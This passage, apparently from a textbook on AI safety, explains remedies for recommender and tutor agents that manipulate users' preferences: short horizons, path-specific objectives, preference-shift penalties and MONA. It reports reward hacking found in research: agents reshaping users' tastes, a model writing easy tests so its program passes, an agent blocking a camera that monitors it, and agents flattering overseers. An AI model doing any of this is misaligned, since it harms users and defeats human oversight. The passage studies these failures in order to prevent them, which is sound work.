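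*Short horizons* are the simplest remedy. An agent that counts four weeks of ratings or fewer has no reason to wait for a taste to change. But some influence raises ratings immediately. Suppose a week of outrage earns a rating of 4 and leaves the reader jaded, so that every later week earns 2, whatever the agent sends. An agent that counts only one week chooses the outrage, while one that counts three weeks doesn't, because 4 + 2 + 2 is less than the 9 it could earn without it. Carroll and colleagues find that, under weak conditions, long enough horizons always create incentives to influence people, and that shorter ones can create different incentives.

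A company that picks the best version after eight weeks also restores the longer horizon. Krueger and colleagues suggest swapping learners between groups of users, so that no learner keeps the users it has changed. This suits a large recommender better than a personal coach, which is meant to stay with one person. Swapping would also remove the coach's reward for the fitness it had helped that person build.

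Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed *path-specific objectives* in 2022. These keep the long horizon but exclude gains that arrive by a particular path through the diagram. The reading agent is rewarded with the rating it would have received if the reader's taste had developed in some default way. Gossip then earns a reward of 1 every week. Estimating these hypothetical ratings requires a model of how the reader's taste develops and affects the ratings.

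Designers also have to choose which changes in the user to exclude from the agent's reward. A Spanish tutor must get credit for changing what a student knows, or it has no reason to teach. But students who come to enjoy Spanish generally study more, and if the designers exclude changes in taste, the tutor gets no credit for that extra study. The exclusion also leaves the agent with no reason either to change a user's taste or to protect it, so the agent may still change it by accident.

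A *penalty on predicted preference shift* reduces the agent's reward for changing the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed this for recommenders in 2022 and tested it with simulated users. They trained a model to predict how a policy would shift users' preferences, then penalised shifts outside a range that they treated as safe. The size of the penalty needed depends on whether it applies once or every week. A single penalty for changing the reader's taste has to exceed $2H - 8$, which is 2 points over five weeks but 96 over a year. A penalty of 2 points for every week in which the taste remains changed is enough at any horizon, because gossip then earns $3H - 4$, which is always less than history earns.

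The penalty also needs the right baseline. If it measures change from the reader's taste in the first week, the agent gains by keeping the reader from discovering poetry on their own. Measuring change from how the taste would have developed without the agent avoids this, but nobody observes that development, so the user model has to predict it. The agent then has an incentive to find changes that the model fails to predict, and the prediction becomes another proxy that can stop being reliable under hard optimisation.

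*Approval in advance* comes from *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later, rather than with the whole return as in ordinary RL.

Under MONA, the agent can't gain from changing the user's taste, because next month's ratings never affect the training of this week's choice. But the overseer can look ahead and add points for expected benefits. If they give the first run 3 extra points, it scores 1 + 3 = 4 and beats stretching, which scores 3, assuming that stretching gets no extra points. If they give gossip no extra points, it scores 1 and loses to history. MONA can treat the two cases differently because the overseer knows which one benefits the user.

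In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL can teach the model to write easy tests, because the program is then more likely to pass. MONA removes that incentive by basing the reward for the tests on approval given before anyone knows whether the program passes them. Other experiments used a loan-application task and a simple grid world where the agent could block a camera monitoring it. In these environments, MONA avoided the multi-step hacks that ordinary RL learned.

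The overseer judges each step before seeing its results, so they would probably have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. The agent can still learn to make a single step look better than it is, which is a particular danger if the overseer is the user and enjoys flattery. The overseer also can't object to harms they don't know about, such as the damage plan C does to knees.
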